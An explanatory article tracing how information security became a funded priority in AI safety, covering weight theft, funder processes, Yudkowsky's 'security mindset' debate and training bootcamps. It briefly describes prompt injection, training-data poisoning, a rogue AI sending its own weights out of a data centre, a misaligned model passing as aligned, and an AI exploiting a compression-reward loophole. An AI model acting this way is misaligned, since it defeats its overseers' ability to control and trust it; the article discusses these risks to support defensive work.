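# How security engineering became a funded priority in AI safety

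## What security engineers do and how AI safety work is paid for

Security engineering is the branch of information security that designs, builds and tests protections for computer systems. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, its main task is to protect AI models and the companies that train them from theft and sabotage. For years, people worried about advanced AI praised the way security professionals think but paid few of them. From 2023, philanthropists, companies and governments began to fund and staff this work.

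Information security, or infosec, is the wider profession that includes security engineering. The US standards agency NIST defines it as protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from being read, used, changed, disrupted or destroyed without permission. Its aims are confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (its owners can get to it when they need it). The United States had about 192,900 information security analysts in 2025, with median pay of $129,180, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*.

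### The working week

Much of the work starts from a threat model, a description of who might attack, how, and why. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that a security expert works out who the probable attackers are, what they are capable of, which routes they could use (attack vectors), and which assets most need protection. Both then worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

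Suppose researchers at an AI company want a tool that copies a partly trained model to their workstations. A security engineer reviewing the design asks who might try to steal the model. A criminal might hold it for ransom, while a foreign intelligence service might want to run it. The engineer then considers how they could get it, such as through a stolen password, a tampered-with software library or a bribed colleague. The review may lead to a different design, in which researchers send their questions to a model on a central server instead of keeping their own copies.

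That change is a form of access control, which means deciding which people and programs can use which systems and data. The usual rule, "least privilege", is to give everyone only the access their job requires. This involves issuing and cancelling credentials, dividing networks into separate zones and encrypting stored files. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has advertised for a manager to design such controls for model weights, customer data and training datasets.

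Security engineers also spend part of the week on testing. Anthropic's job posting for an *Application Security Engineer*, with a salary of $300,000 to $405,000, lists duties that include reviewing designs before anyone builds them, ranking known flaws and getting them fixed, and running a "bug bounty", which pays outsiders who report flaws. Some engineers attack their own employer's systems to find weak points. In a 2023 review of the profession for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bloomfield noted that only very large organisations have such "red team" jobs; others buy short tests from consultancies.

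Defences fail, so security engineers also monitor for intrusions. They write rules that raise an alarm when, say, an account starts moving far more data than usual. When an alarm is real, the team begins incident response, which means finding out what the intruder reached, cutting off their access, repairing the damage and closing the route they used. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* role covers outside attacks and insider threats, meaning employees who abuse their access, and includes on-call duty.

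AI now does much of this work. In a 2026 posting, Anthropic described Claude as its application security team's primary tool, which drives code analysis, writes fixes, sorts incoming bug reports and helps with threat models. Security engineers still have to work with people, though. Security measures usually create obstacles for colleagues, and Bloomfield thought that explaining the measures could matter as much as technical knowledge.

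It is also hard to tell from outside whether any of this has worked. A year without a known break-in may mean good defences, no serious attacker, or an attacker nobody noticed. *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) describes how software security moved from attacking finished programs, to analysing their code, to setting standards for how they are built, and the field still has no way to measure how secure a system is. Buyers and funders have to judge the people and the process instead.

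### What an AI company has to protect

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Security engineers use the term "exfiltration" for copying data out of a protected system without authorisation. In its study of how model weights could be stolen, the research organisation RAND (2024) gave two reasons for guarding weights before anything else.

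There are two reasons to guard a model's weights. The first is that stealing them gives a thief the result of all the expensive work of making the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments), and a thief could run it without the maker's restrictions or monitoring. The second is that weights are practical to guard. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, which makes them slow to move and easier to watch, and few people need to read the whole file. A model's architecture, its structure before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorize. Neither reason applies once a company has published a model's weights, because guarding the company's own copy no longer prevents others from getting them.

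Algorithms are harder to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, as one of three main inputs to modern AI, along with data and computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a valuable one can leak in a conversation at a party.

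Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, but only that model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the danger from a stolen method therefore depends much more on who has taken it.

Training data need protection against tampering as well as theft. RAND considered keeping the data secret a less promising goal, because companies scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from dealers. But an attacker who can alter the data may be able to alter the model. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) counts such "poisoning" among the main attacks on AI systems. Computing power is also a target. An intruder in a company's data centre could disrupt a training run, or use the processors to run a model they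 could not otherwise afford to run.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

People use "AI security" for three things, and money for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The oldest of the three is protecting AI systems from people. Lin and colleagues define it as resilience against intentional attacks, and break each case into an asset worth having, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability that lets the adversary in. Their definition covers quite different jobs, such as stopping a spy from copying weights and preventing "prompt injection", in which an attacker makes a model misbehave by hiding instructions in text it reads. The growth in funding since 2023, which the following sections trace, mainly concerns this kind of work, above all guarding weights and the companies that hold them.

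"AI security" can also mean protecting computers from AI. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving but was writing in a personal capacity, divides this into defending systems against "rogue" AI, which takes actions nobody authorised, and responding to AI's growing usefulness for hacking. The methods overlap with ordinary infosec. An AI agent that tried to send its own weights out of a data centre would have to cross the same network boundary as a human thief, and the same monitoring might catch either. Rogue AI is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent. They count accidents and misaligned goals as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems, and the adversaries they list are hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders. Under this scheme, a model that works against its operators of its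 own accord is a safety failure, even though security engineers would have to contain it.

Since 2025 some governments have used "AI security" as a new name for AI safety in general. The UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a press release of 14 February 2025, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and said that its work would not change. That work dealt with the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and according to the press release it would not cover bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in a statement recorded in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle also spoke of risks that might come "from the models themselves", which is the traditional concern of AI safety. Very little of this is information security in the sense of protecting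 systems from intruders.

The word "safety" had earlier been used to cover security as well. Lin and colleagues observe that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 put malicious use of AI under "safety". Funders mix the terms too. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, describes Open Philanthropy's whole AI risk programme, but information security in the strict sense is one of four technical safeguards it lists. So the word "security" in a budget's title is weak evidence that any of the money will go to security engineers.

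### How philanthropists pay for AI safety

AI companies hire their own security engineers and pay them out of revenue and investment. The usual argument for charities to fund security as well is that a company counts its own losses from a theft but not the harm to everybody else. Bloomfield made the general point that a hack often does more harm to the people who trusted a company than to the company itself, and Berger and Oehlsen argued that firms have comparatively weak commercial reasons to invest in AI safety and security. Charities can pay for studies, standards and training that no single company has reason to buy. However, a company also loses a great deal if a competitor steals its best model, and a funder could reasonably have decided to let the companies pay for security themselves.

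AI safety has depended on a few large funders. Few philanthropists were interested in the field when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) entered it in 2015. Its size gives its grantmaking habits unusual influence. According to its *Custom grant portfolios*, it has conducted more than 5,000 formal grant investigations and directed over $4 billion to recipients across all causes since 2012.

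According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a staff investigator usually finds a person or organisation to fund, has a first conversation with them and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, the full investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time; complex grants take four to six months. The investigator then sends a fuller case to senior staff and leadership, who often decide within a week or two. An outside funding partner does the legal checks and formally approves the payment. More than 99.5 percent of grants that reach this last stage go through, so the investigator and senior staff in effect decide which grants are made.

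Grants can bypass the full procedure in two common ways. In an open call for proposals, the funder announces what it wants and invites applications; Berger and Oehlsen mention a $40 million call for technical AI safety research. Certain senior staff can also make discretionary grants from small pools of money without the standard approval. Coefficient Giving runs open calls only occasionally, and its staff find most of the recipients themselves.

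This arrangement works well for subjects the staff know. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that the best way to make outstanding grants was to build trust with programme officers who were experts in their areas and rely heavily on their judgment. It also leaned towards backing people over judging projects in detail, and backing people requires knowing whom to trust.

Without such an officer, nobody looks for recipients in a field, and nobody can write a case for a grant that senior staff would approve. An open call helps less than one might expect, because somebody still has to think of including the field and be able to tell good applications from bad ones. Everyone involved can therefore believe that the field is important and still make no grants in it. Zabel and Muehlhauser described a similar problem when they admitted that their limited knowledge of the security field made it harder to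 attract and evaluate candidates.

Relying on an outside expert's judgment does not fully solve the problem either. In the discussion under Bloomfield's review, one participant described asking the security chief of a large technology company how AI start-ups should deal with the theft of powerful technology. One recommendation was to buy cyber insurance, which is sensible for protecting a firm's finances but does nothing for others the stolen technology might harm. A single anecdote cannot show how common this mismatch is, but it shows why a funder might hesitate to defer to a well-qualified outsider.

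### Five signs of standing

Praise is therefore a poor guide to whether a field has standing with funders. Five things are easier to observe:

1. A named budget or call for proposals. A funder that sets money aside for infosec has decided in advance that it wants such work. Including infosec in a long list of interests commits it to much less.

2. Specialist staff at the funder. Because grants start with an investigator, the arrival of someone who can judge a security proposal may matter before any money moves. A general AI safety officer who takes an interest in the subject counts for something, though not for as much.

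3. Organisations built for the purpose. Chaver describes a division of labour in which a research organisation defines a problem, a technical organisation turns the proposed answer into something usable, and sales, standards or regulation then spread it. A field that has only the research organisations is still at an early stage.

4. A count of the people at work. Chaver estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced five kinds of AI infrastructure security with existential risk in mind, the equivalent of perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. The method was rough: Chaver listed organisations and estimated the contributors at each, and probably missed work that was not public. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be tiny beside the profession as a whole.

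5. Adoption by the intended users, mainly AI companies and governments. This is the most important sign and the hardest to check. A company can cite a security standard in a published policy long before it has installed the controls, and RAND accepted that companies cannot responsibly disclose everything about their defences.

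## The "security mindset" as an argument about alignment, 2008 to 2023

The phrase "security mindset" comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who used it for the habit of looking for ways to make a system fail. In the 2010s, people worried about advanced AI applied it to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They argued that alignment researchers would have to think the way good security professionals do. This is different from arguing that AI companies need security professionals, and someone could accept the argument about alignment without funding any security work.

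### Schneier's essay

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card to send to the company, which would post ants to the address on it. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He had a similar reaction to SmartWater, a traceable liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

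In his account, engineers think about how to make things work, while security people look for ways to make them fail. He suspected that this outlook was much harder to teach than technical knowledge such as cryptography, but he praised a University of Washington course that tried to teach it. One of its students had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and asked whether a thief could do the same.

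Engineers commenting on the essay objected that good engineering has always involved thinking about failure. Another reader replied that engineers mostly study failures nobody intends, such as a flood weakening the soil under a building, while security professionals study failures that an intelligent opponent causes on purpose. In *Security is Mathematics*, a reply from the same year, Colin Percival disputed the essay's point about teaching. He thought the mindset was not special to security professionals and that universities had trained people in it for centuries.

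### From hackers to AI

In November 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the alignment nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the argument in two fictional dialogues between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. A page on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and alignment, makes much of the same argument with more examples from AI.

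The argument begins with the difference between hitting a flaw by accident and searching for one deliberately. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* gives the example of a program that takes in one kilobyte of data at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has only one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of being one of them. At a billion random inputs a second, the first failure would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. But an attacker who understands the program may find a bad input in an afternoon. A long record of trouble-free use is therefore weak evidence that a system will survive a deliberate search for its flaws.

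Coral then distinguishes two ways to defend such a system. The first is "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, and the second is a deeper skill of relying on fewer assumptions. Her main example is a computer that checks users' passwords.

The simplest design keeps everyone's passwords in a file. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file and hides it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it as well. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must store the key, which a thief may also be able to steal. Amber could encrypt that key with a second one hidden elsewhere, and continue until she had seven. The extra keys add little, because a thief who got past the protections on the first two can probably get the other five the same way. The additional code might even contain the flaw that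 lets the thief in.

All these designs assume that nobody can read certain parts of the disk. The better solution avoids that assumption by storing a "one-way hash" of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but extremely hard to reverse. A thief who copies the file of hashes therefore does not get the passwords. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

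The thief can still hash millions of common passwords and look for matches. The designer therefore adds a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, which makes hashes calculated in advance useless. Coral would still protect the file in case the hash function has an unknown weakness, but the system no longer depends on that protection.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives an example of an assumption that the designer never noticed making. A builder puts a password-protected machine in a fortress and proves mathematically that it can only answer "Yep" or "Nope". The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover how long the machine takes to answer. The machine compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker can time the replies and work out the password character by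 character. For a password of 20 lower-case letters, this cuts the search from about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities to at most 520, although the attacker has to repeat each guess many times to average out random delays.

Yudkowsky then applies this to AI. He thinks the danger comes from optimisation, the systematic search for a particular result, whether or not an enemy is doing the searching. Arbital's best example concerns the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Both might help it find patterns, but it could score far higher by producing long streams of zeros, encrypting them and then revealing the key. Encrypted data look random and barely compress, but with the key these streams would shrink to almost nothing. A strong enough search for high scores would find this loophole without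 anyone attacking the rule.

If that is right, alignment researchers should design AI systems as Coral designs password checks. Yudkowsky recounts a conversation about how to monitor an AI that might improve itself overnight. The other person thought such fast improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the design should not depend on that guess. He said the system should measure its own improvement and pause at a set limit until a programmer approves, so that it is safe however fast it improves.

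The comparison with cryptography is weaker here than it looks. The automatic stop removes an assumption about speed, but it works only if the system measures its own improvement correctly. Yudkowsky accepted that the system might fail for some other reason. Cryptographers also have hash functions that specialists have spent years trying to break, and alignment researchers had nothing comparable in 2017.

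Arbital also sets a limit on the analogy with computer security. Security professionals expect adversaries and try to make attacks harder. According to Arbital, this would probably fail against an AI much more intelligent than any human, so the first line of defence has to be building an AI with no goal that would lead it to harm people. Locking the AI in a bunker may be a sensible precaution, but only as a backup. On this view, the work that security engineers actually do comes second to research on the AI's goals.

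### Objections and replies

An early objection appeared in the comments on the Arbital page. A researcher who had mild disagreements with MIRI argued that it had treated two problems as one. In the first, people give an AI a badly chosen goal, which it then achieves too well. In the second, they train it for one goal and get a system that pursues another. The researcher accepted that both were real problems but saw no defence of the claim that the second resembled computer security. Someone replied on the same page that a system with the wrong goal might deliberately pass for one with the right goal, so fixing every known flaw would prove little, as in cryptography. That reply works only if training does produce such systems, and the security analogy cannot settle whether it does.

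The fullest criticism came in March 2023, after Yudkowsky argued on the Bankless podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) put the chance of disaster at around 5 percent and argued that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. He pointed to changes that work in machine learning but would ruin a security system. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network with little loss of performance, or add together the changes from two training runs to get a model good at both tasks. Swapping two steps in a cryptographic procedure usually produces nonsense or opens a serious security hole.

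This shows that neural networks tolerate a lot of disruption, but it does not answer Coral's argument about rare inputs. Her imaginary program also survives almost anything that happens at random, but it fails when somebody searches for the input that breaks it. Neural networks have the same weakness. Pope himself noted that ChatGPT behaved well in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but failed quickly against a clever user.

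Pope's better argument was that training a model, unlike defending a computer system, does not involve an adversary searching for weaknesses. A defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to use the ones that get through. An alignment method that works 99 percent of the time does not decay like this, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, does not look for ways round it. Attempts to break ChatGPT's rules came from its users, not from the model itself. Pope accepted that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but said that this possible future AI could not sabotage today's research.

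Defenders replied that the analogy had always been about the search for loopholes, and that software was only the familiar example. Training searches a vast range of possible programs for one that scores well, and it can find one that does so for the wrong reasons. In the discussion of Pope's post, one commenter agreed that training is not trying to trick anyone, but thought that the choice of scoring rule and data largely determines whether the resulting AI will be an adversary. The two sides were close on the logic but disagreed about how often ordinary training would produce a dangerous system, and neither the password example nor layer-swapping shows how often that would happen.

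Other critics distrusted the culture of the security profession. On LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, commenters argued that the profession rewards people for naming dangers. People forget warnings about attacks that never come, while an expert who correctly dismisses a possible attack gets little credit because the answer seems obvious afterward. The safest way to build a reputation is therefore to list everything that could go wrong. Security researchers partly correct for this by demanding a "proof of concept", a working demonstration of the attack. One commenter recalled that "Rowhammer", a way of corrupting data in a computer's memory, caused little panic because it was so hard to carry out. Researchers cannot produce a proof of concept for an attack on an AI that does not exist yet.

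Yudkowsky answered that a failure can matter even if nobody would exploit it, because it proves that the designer misunderstood the system. He borrowed the point from *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a 2008 post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. In the post's example, companies sent email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, and assumed that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, which included bank statements and details of military sites in Iraq.

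But not every flaw deserves this much attention. Arbital concedes that the makers of a word processor can reasonably wait for customers to complain, and reserves the stricter standard for systems such as space probes, nuclear reactors and advanced AI. Similarly, a commenter on Yudkowsky's second dialogue noted that banks accept some fraud every year because preventing all of it would cost more. The case for treating AI like a reactor therefore depends on how bad and how irreversible its failures would be, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about the security mindset. The argument over Yudkowsky's methods was still going in November 2025, when *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticized him and his colleague Nate Soares for relying on parables and analogies instead of evidence.

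### What the argument paid for

The idea of working on computer security itself had come up years before the dialogues. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, a 2012 LessWrong post by the programmer behind the popular free cryptography library Crypto++, responded to Nick Szabo, a writer on digital money and law. Szabo thought that talk of AI goals was hopelessly vague and that computer security questions were the only useful ones. The programmer had once agreed and started Crypto++ partly to help defend against hostile superintelligent machines.

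Two arguments had turned the programmer, who had real security skills, away from security work. Attackers seemed to have the advantage in every part of security except cryptography. And nobody could say what it meant for a person or a robot to be "secure" against manipulation without first saying what their goals were, which brought the problem back to alignment.

MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, a post that came before the dialogues, lists the security mindset among the traits MIRI looked for in potential employees and collaborators. Arbital describes an initiation in which MIRI asked each new researcher to write a short program for an imaginary computer of unlimited power. The program had to do something useful, or destroy the world if the researcher did not feel able to write a useful one. Senior colleagues then argued about what it would actually do. The exercise is good practice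 in finding hidden flaws, but it does not protect computer networks.

MIRI did consult security experts. MIRI (2014) cited an interview that Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, had done with the computer security pioneer Roger Schell. MIRI wanted to know whether people could usefully study a danger long before it arrived. One encouraging precedent was that research on covert channels, which are hidden ways of passing information out of a system, began decades before anyone saw them used in practice. The interview helped MIRI defend early alignment research but did not lead to a security programme.

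Yudkowsky came closest to asking for actual security work in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). It describes what an organisation would need in order to responsibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky wrote it in 2017, but MIRI published it only in May 2022, after staff had repeatedly failed to produce a revised version they liked.

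MIRI's 2017 strategy statement had given a shorter list of conditions, which included trustworthy leadership, enough resources, a security mindset and "strong opsec" (operational security, or keeping an organisation's secrets from outsiders). MIRI listed opsec and the security mindset separately, so it knew that an organisation could have one without the other. It also believed that no existing project met all the conditions.

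MIRI chose to work on the theory of how AI systems reason, hoping to steer developers towards designs that would be easier to align, rather than call for funding to improve security at AI companies. When *Six Dimensions* finally came out, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said the organisation mainly lacked people with promising new alignment ideas and executives who could run large alignment projects. He did not mention security engineers. MIRI may have bought security help without announcing it, but its stated priorities were elsewhere. It moved closer to practical security only later. Lisa Thiergart, who joined in 2023, founded its technical governance team in February 2024, and her work included AI security.

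Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, suggests one reason people who admired security professionals were slow to hire them. In it, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that trade goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once the prototype works. Amber proposes giving him an adviser. Coral replies that an adviser would lose every argument about cost and delay. She says that even a company building a secure operating system would need three experienced security professionals working full-time with real authority, one of them a co-founder. She would allow the drone project at least two extra years or 50 percent more development time, whichever was less.

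For AI companies, this is a strong case for employing security professionals and giving them power. But Coral also tells Amber that people who lack the security mindset cannot recognise who has it. If Amber tried to fund a safer competitor, she would probably choose another Mr. Topaz, or someone who sounded worried but lacked the mindset. A philanthropist who believed this had little reason to start spending.

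Coral was probably too pessimistic. One commenter described a medical equipment company that made its own software developer head of security, then paid for training, consultants and trips to hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire good people. Funders could have learned the same way, but it would have taken years and some wasted money. Muehlhauser later moved to Open Philanthropy, and in 2019 he and Claire Zabel urged people concerned about global catastrophic risks to consider careers in information security, mentioning the security mindset as only one of several reasons.

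## The search for security specialists and the programmes set up to train them

In February 2018, five years before the growth in funding began, Open Philanthropy started looking for a full-time information security expert to help the organisations it funded. It still hadn't filled the role when Zabel and Muehlhauser published *Information security careers for GCR reduction* in 2019. "GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk, the funders' term for dangers that could harm humanity worldwide. Writing in a personal capacity, they explained why the search had failed and suggested that some of their readers learn the skills.

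### Why Open Philanthropy found nobody

Open Philanthropy wanted one expert to work out which security measures were feasible and how well they would deter attackers, help grantees put them in place, and build up a field of security experts working on catastrophic risks.

Senior security professionals, including some candidates for the job, kept telling Open Philanthropy that the job market favoured candidates. Talented experts could choose from many jobs, often leading large teams on interesting projects, with six- to seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy could afford to compete on salary, though Zabel and Muehlhauser did not say how much it offered. But it could not offer the prestige of a large technology company, which helps a security professional get the next job. The work also did not match a familiar title such as security analyst or chief information security officer, which put off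 candidates who were wary of career risks.

Open Philanthropy's staff also knew too little about security to judge candidates well, so they needed a security expert they trusted in order to choose one. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that more people who shared their concerns would go into security, partly because some of them could then advise on whom to hire.

Choosing the wrong security expert could have done serious harm. The expert would probably have seen confidential information and learned where grantees' defences were weak. Grantees might also have felt unable to turn away someone they had doubts about if their funder had sent that person. Open Philanthropy was therefore more cautious than it would have been about an employee who worked only with its own staff.

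Most of these problems were specific to this job. An AI company hiring a security engineer for its own systems could offer a recognised title and would have no grantees to worry about. The failed search is therefore weak evidence that security professionals were unwilling to work on AI risk. It shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for security work in 2018, at least on a small scale.

Other organisations later took on parts of the job. RAND studied which measures would stop which attackers. Open Philanthropy's *Wavefront Security* records a $206,464 grant to a company of the same name to provide subsidised security services to nonprofits. Longterm Wiki's *Wavefront Security* dates the grant to September 2024, more than six years after the search began. Open Philanthropy could probably have divided the work like this much sooner, but it had no specialist to oversee the parts. Its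 successor, Coefficient Giving, was still recruiting a security grantmaker in 2026.

### The case for security careers in 2019

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected increasingly skilled and well-funded attackers, including governments, to target leading AI projects as the projects' technology improved. They saw two dangers if the attackers succeeded.

One concern was that the first people to use very powerful AI might be malicious or careless. A company can spend years making a system safe, but this achieves little if someone steals the system and runs it without the same precautions.

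Theft could also make a race between AI developers worse. Suppose a company is a year ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend six months of that lead on safety tests. If the rival steals its model, the lead disappears, and the company may release its next system early to get ahead again. Zabel and Muehlhauser feared that such pressure would leave too little time to do alignment research and check that systems were reliable. They said this view was common among people who had studied the subject for several years, though those people disagreed about the details and about which risks were largest.

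Better security could also have bad effects. Several years later, Chaver reviewed the field for Coefficient Giving and listed some objections to working on it. If nobody can steal the leading AI, its owner may gain a dangerous amount of power, and a rival country that cannot copy the technology might attack to stop it. Security might also be too expensive, and attackers can get around technical defences by persuading people to help them. Chaver thought these concerns were reasonable but still wanted more people in the field. The objection about power is strong for anyone who distrusts the leading company or government. The 2019 argument works best if the leading developer is more careful than the likely thieves.

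Zabel and Muehlhauser also had to explain why AI companies would not simply hire the people they needed. They argued that a new member of a security team would do a lot of good if they were better at the job, or understood the dangers of AI better, than whoever would otherwise have been hired. Someone worried about global catastrophe might, for example, focus more on defending against foreign governments, or make the company more interested in preventing accidents.

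Security specialists could also work outside AI companies, for groups studying how to stop engineered pandemics, whose research can uncover weaknesses that would help an attacker. For example, a team examining how countries develop medical countermeasures might note a gap so that somebody can close it, and a foreign weapons programme could steal the notes. Zabel and Muehlhauser said such concerns were already making it harder for Open Philanthropy and its grantees to study parts of the subject.

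They also saw a use for cryptography in agreements between rival AI developers or countries. One possible tool was the zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to show that it was keeping to an agreed limit on computing power without disclosing what it was building.

They thought there was demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in jobs focused on catastrophic risks, mostly in AI. They expected that demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and called it "plausible" that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and cyberattacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated.

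Nobody can score this forecast precisely, because it gives no number for "plausible" and demand is hard to count. But 25 already looks too low, since Chaver estimated the work on AI infrastructure security alone at the equivalent of 40 to 60 full-time people. Even 75 experts would be about one for every 2,500 information security analysts in the United States. Many people in the profession had the right skills, but very few were looking for this kind of work.

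Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested training in a strong security team at Google or another large technology company, or perhaps at an intelligence agency such as the American NSA or the British GCHQ. They said that they had not looked into this closely and that the people they consulted disagreed. They warned readers not to switch careers unless they could accept the risk of having no directly relevant job within the next couple of years.

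The choice of employer matters because a security job may not teach someone how to protect an AI company. *Information Security: Become a Hacker, Not a Consultant* describes one person's experience of working in security consulting and learning little that seemed useful for important problems. The job mostly taught ways to make slides and get through administrative work faster, so the writer also studied security independently.

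### A priority career from 2023

In 2019, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours collected the names of people interested in security jobs while it considered whether to research information security as a career path. It added information security to its list of priority careers only in April 2023, and gave its reasons in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*.

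Its main argument, close to the one from 2019, was that even if the developers of advanced AI or biotechnology were careful, theft could put the technology in the hands of more reckless people, and that poor security might also encourage a race. 80,000 Hours added that people looking for socially useful careers underrated the field, so each talented newcomer could make a large difference.

People at important organisations, particularly AI companies, often told 80,000 Hours that security jobs were very important but hard to fill. Many wanted candidates who cared about preventing catastrophes. These reports matter because AI companies lacked some of Open Philanthropy's disadvantages as an employer. But 80,000 Hours did not say how many jobs were vacant or for how long, and employers in many industries complain that good staff are hard to find.

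The career was also a fairly safe choice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of information security analysts in the United States to grow by 35 percent between 2021 and 2031. Anyone who failed to get a job protecting an AI company could probably find well-paid security work elsewhere. But the same growth made hiring harder for charities because it gave candidates more alternatives.

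The full career review, by Bloomfield, begins with a break-in from the 2016 US presidential election. John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign, received an email telling him to change his Gmail password. A campaign aide recognised it as a fake but, by his own account, typed "legitimate" when he meant "illegitimate". Podesta or one of his staff then clicked the link, and Russian intelligence hackers got about 60,000 messages. The example shows how much can depend on a small security team, and that recognising an attack is not enough to stop it.

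Bloomfield advised beginners to look first for jobs where experienced colleagues could teach them. Small charities are often bad places to start because they may have only one security specialist. Bloomfield also warned about "security theatre", measures that satisfy regulators or customers without making an organisation much safer. Many security professionals find they have little effect on how secure their employer is.

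Readers of the review disagreed about whether the field needed many people with a special interest in catastrophic risks. One asked why an AI safety organisation couldn't hire ordinary contractors and explain its particular worries to them. Another replied that a company with altruistic aims had tried this. The company clearly told its contractors that it wanted protection against attacks that could stop it from achieving its mission, but they wrote policies designed to reassure customers and told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale.

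The first reader then suggested a small consultancy to help organisations choose and brief contractors, which would require far fewer specialists. Someone else thought each organisation should have its own head of security, who would have the power to make decisions and be personally responsible for the results. A consultancy could help find that person. If either was right, the field needed a few experienced people with good judgment more than it needed many new entrants.

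### Courses for people worried about AI

Open Philanthropy also began to pay for training. At least three of its grants went to programmes for developing security skills:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Israel | $139,228 | A pilot programme to develop information security talent |
| Conjecture | $223,134 | A four-week AI security bootcamp for twenty people |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $42,807 | A cybersecurity bootcamp lasting several weeks, for students interested in AI safety |

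Effective Altruism Israel belongs to a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy's one-sentence description of the group's training programme did not say whom it would train or how. The grant to the student bootcamp probably dates from around winter 2024–25, because it appears in Open Philanthropy's records beside support for a research programme's session that winter.

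The three grants total $405,169, almost exactly the top of the yearly salary range that Anthropic has advertised for one application security engineer. Open Philanthropy was testing an idea cheaply, and the amounts do not suggest that it had made security training a major priority.

The grant to Conjecture, an AI company in London, is the easiest to trace. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists the grant. It comes to about $11,200 for each of the course's twenty planned places. The course was almost certainly the AI Security Bootcamp (AISB), which the Conjecture engineer Pranav Gade created. AISB had the same length and subject, and its *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* names Open Philanthropy as the bootcamp's supporter.

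The bootcamp ran in London in August 2025, with all expenses paid. It was for AI safety researchers and engineers who understood machine learning but were fairly new to security. They began with cryptography and computer networks, then moved on to protecting the specialised chips that run AI models. After that they studied attacks on the models themselves, such as hiding a harmful behaviour in a model by tampering with its training data. Most days began with a lecture or a close look at a real vulnerability, followed by hours of pair programming. In the last week, each participant worked with a mentor on a project, such as repeating a famous cyberattack in a controlled setting.

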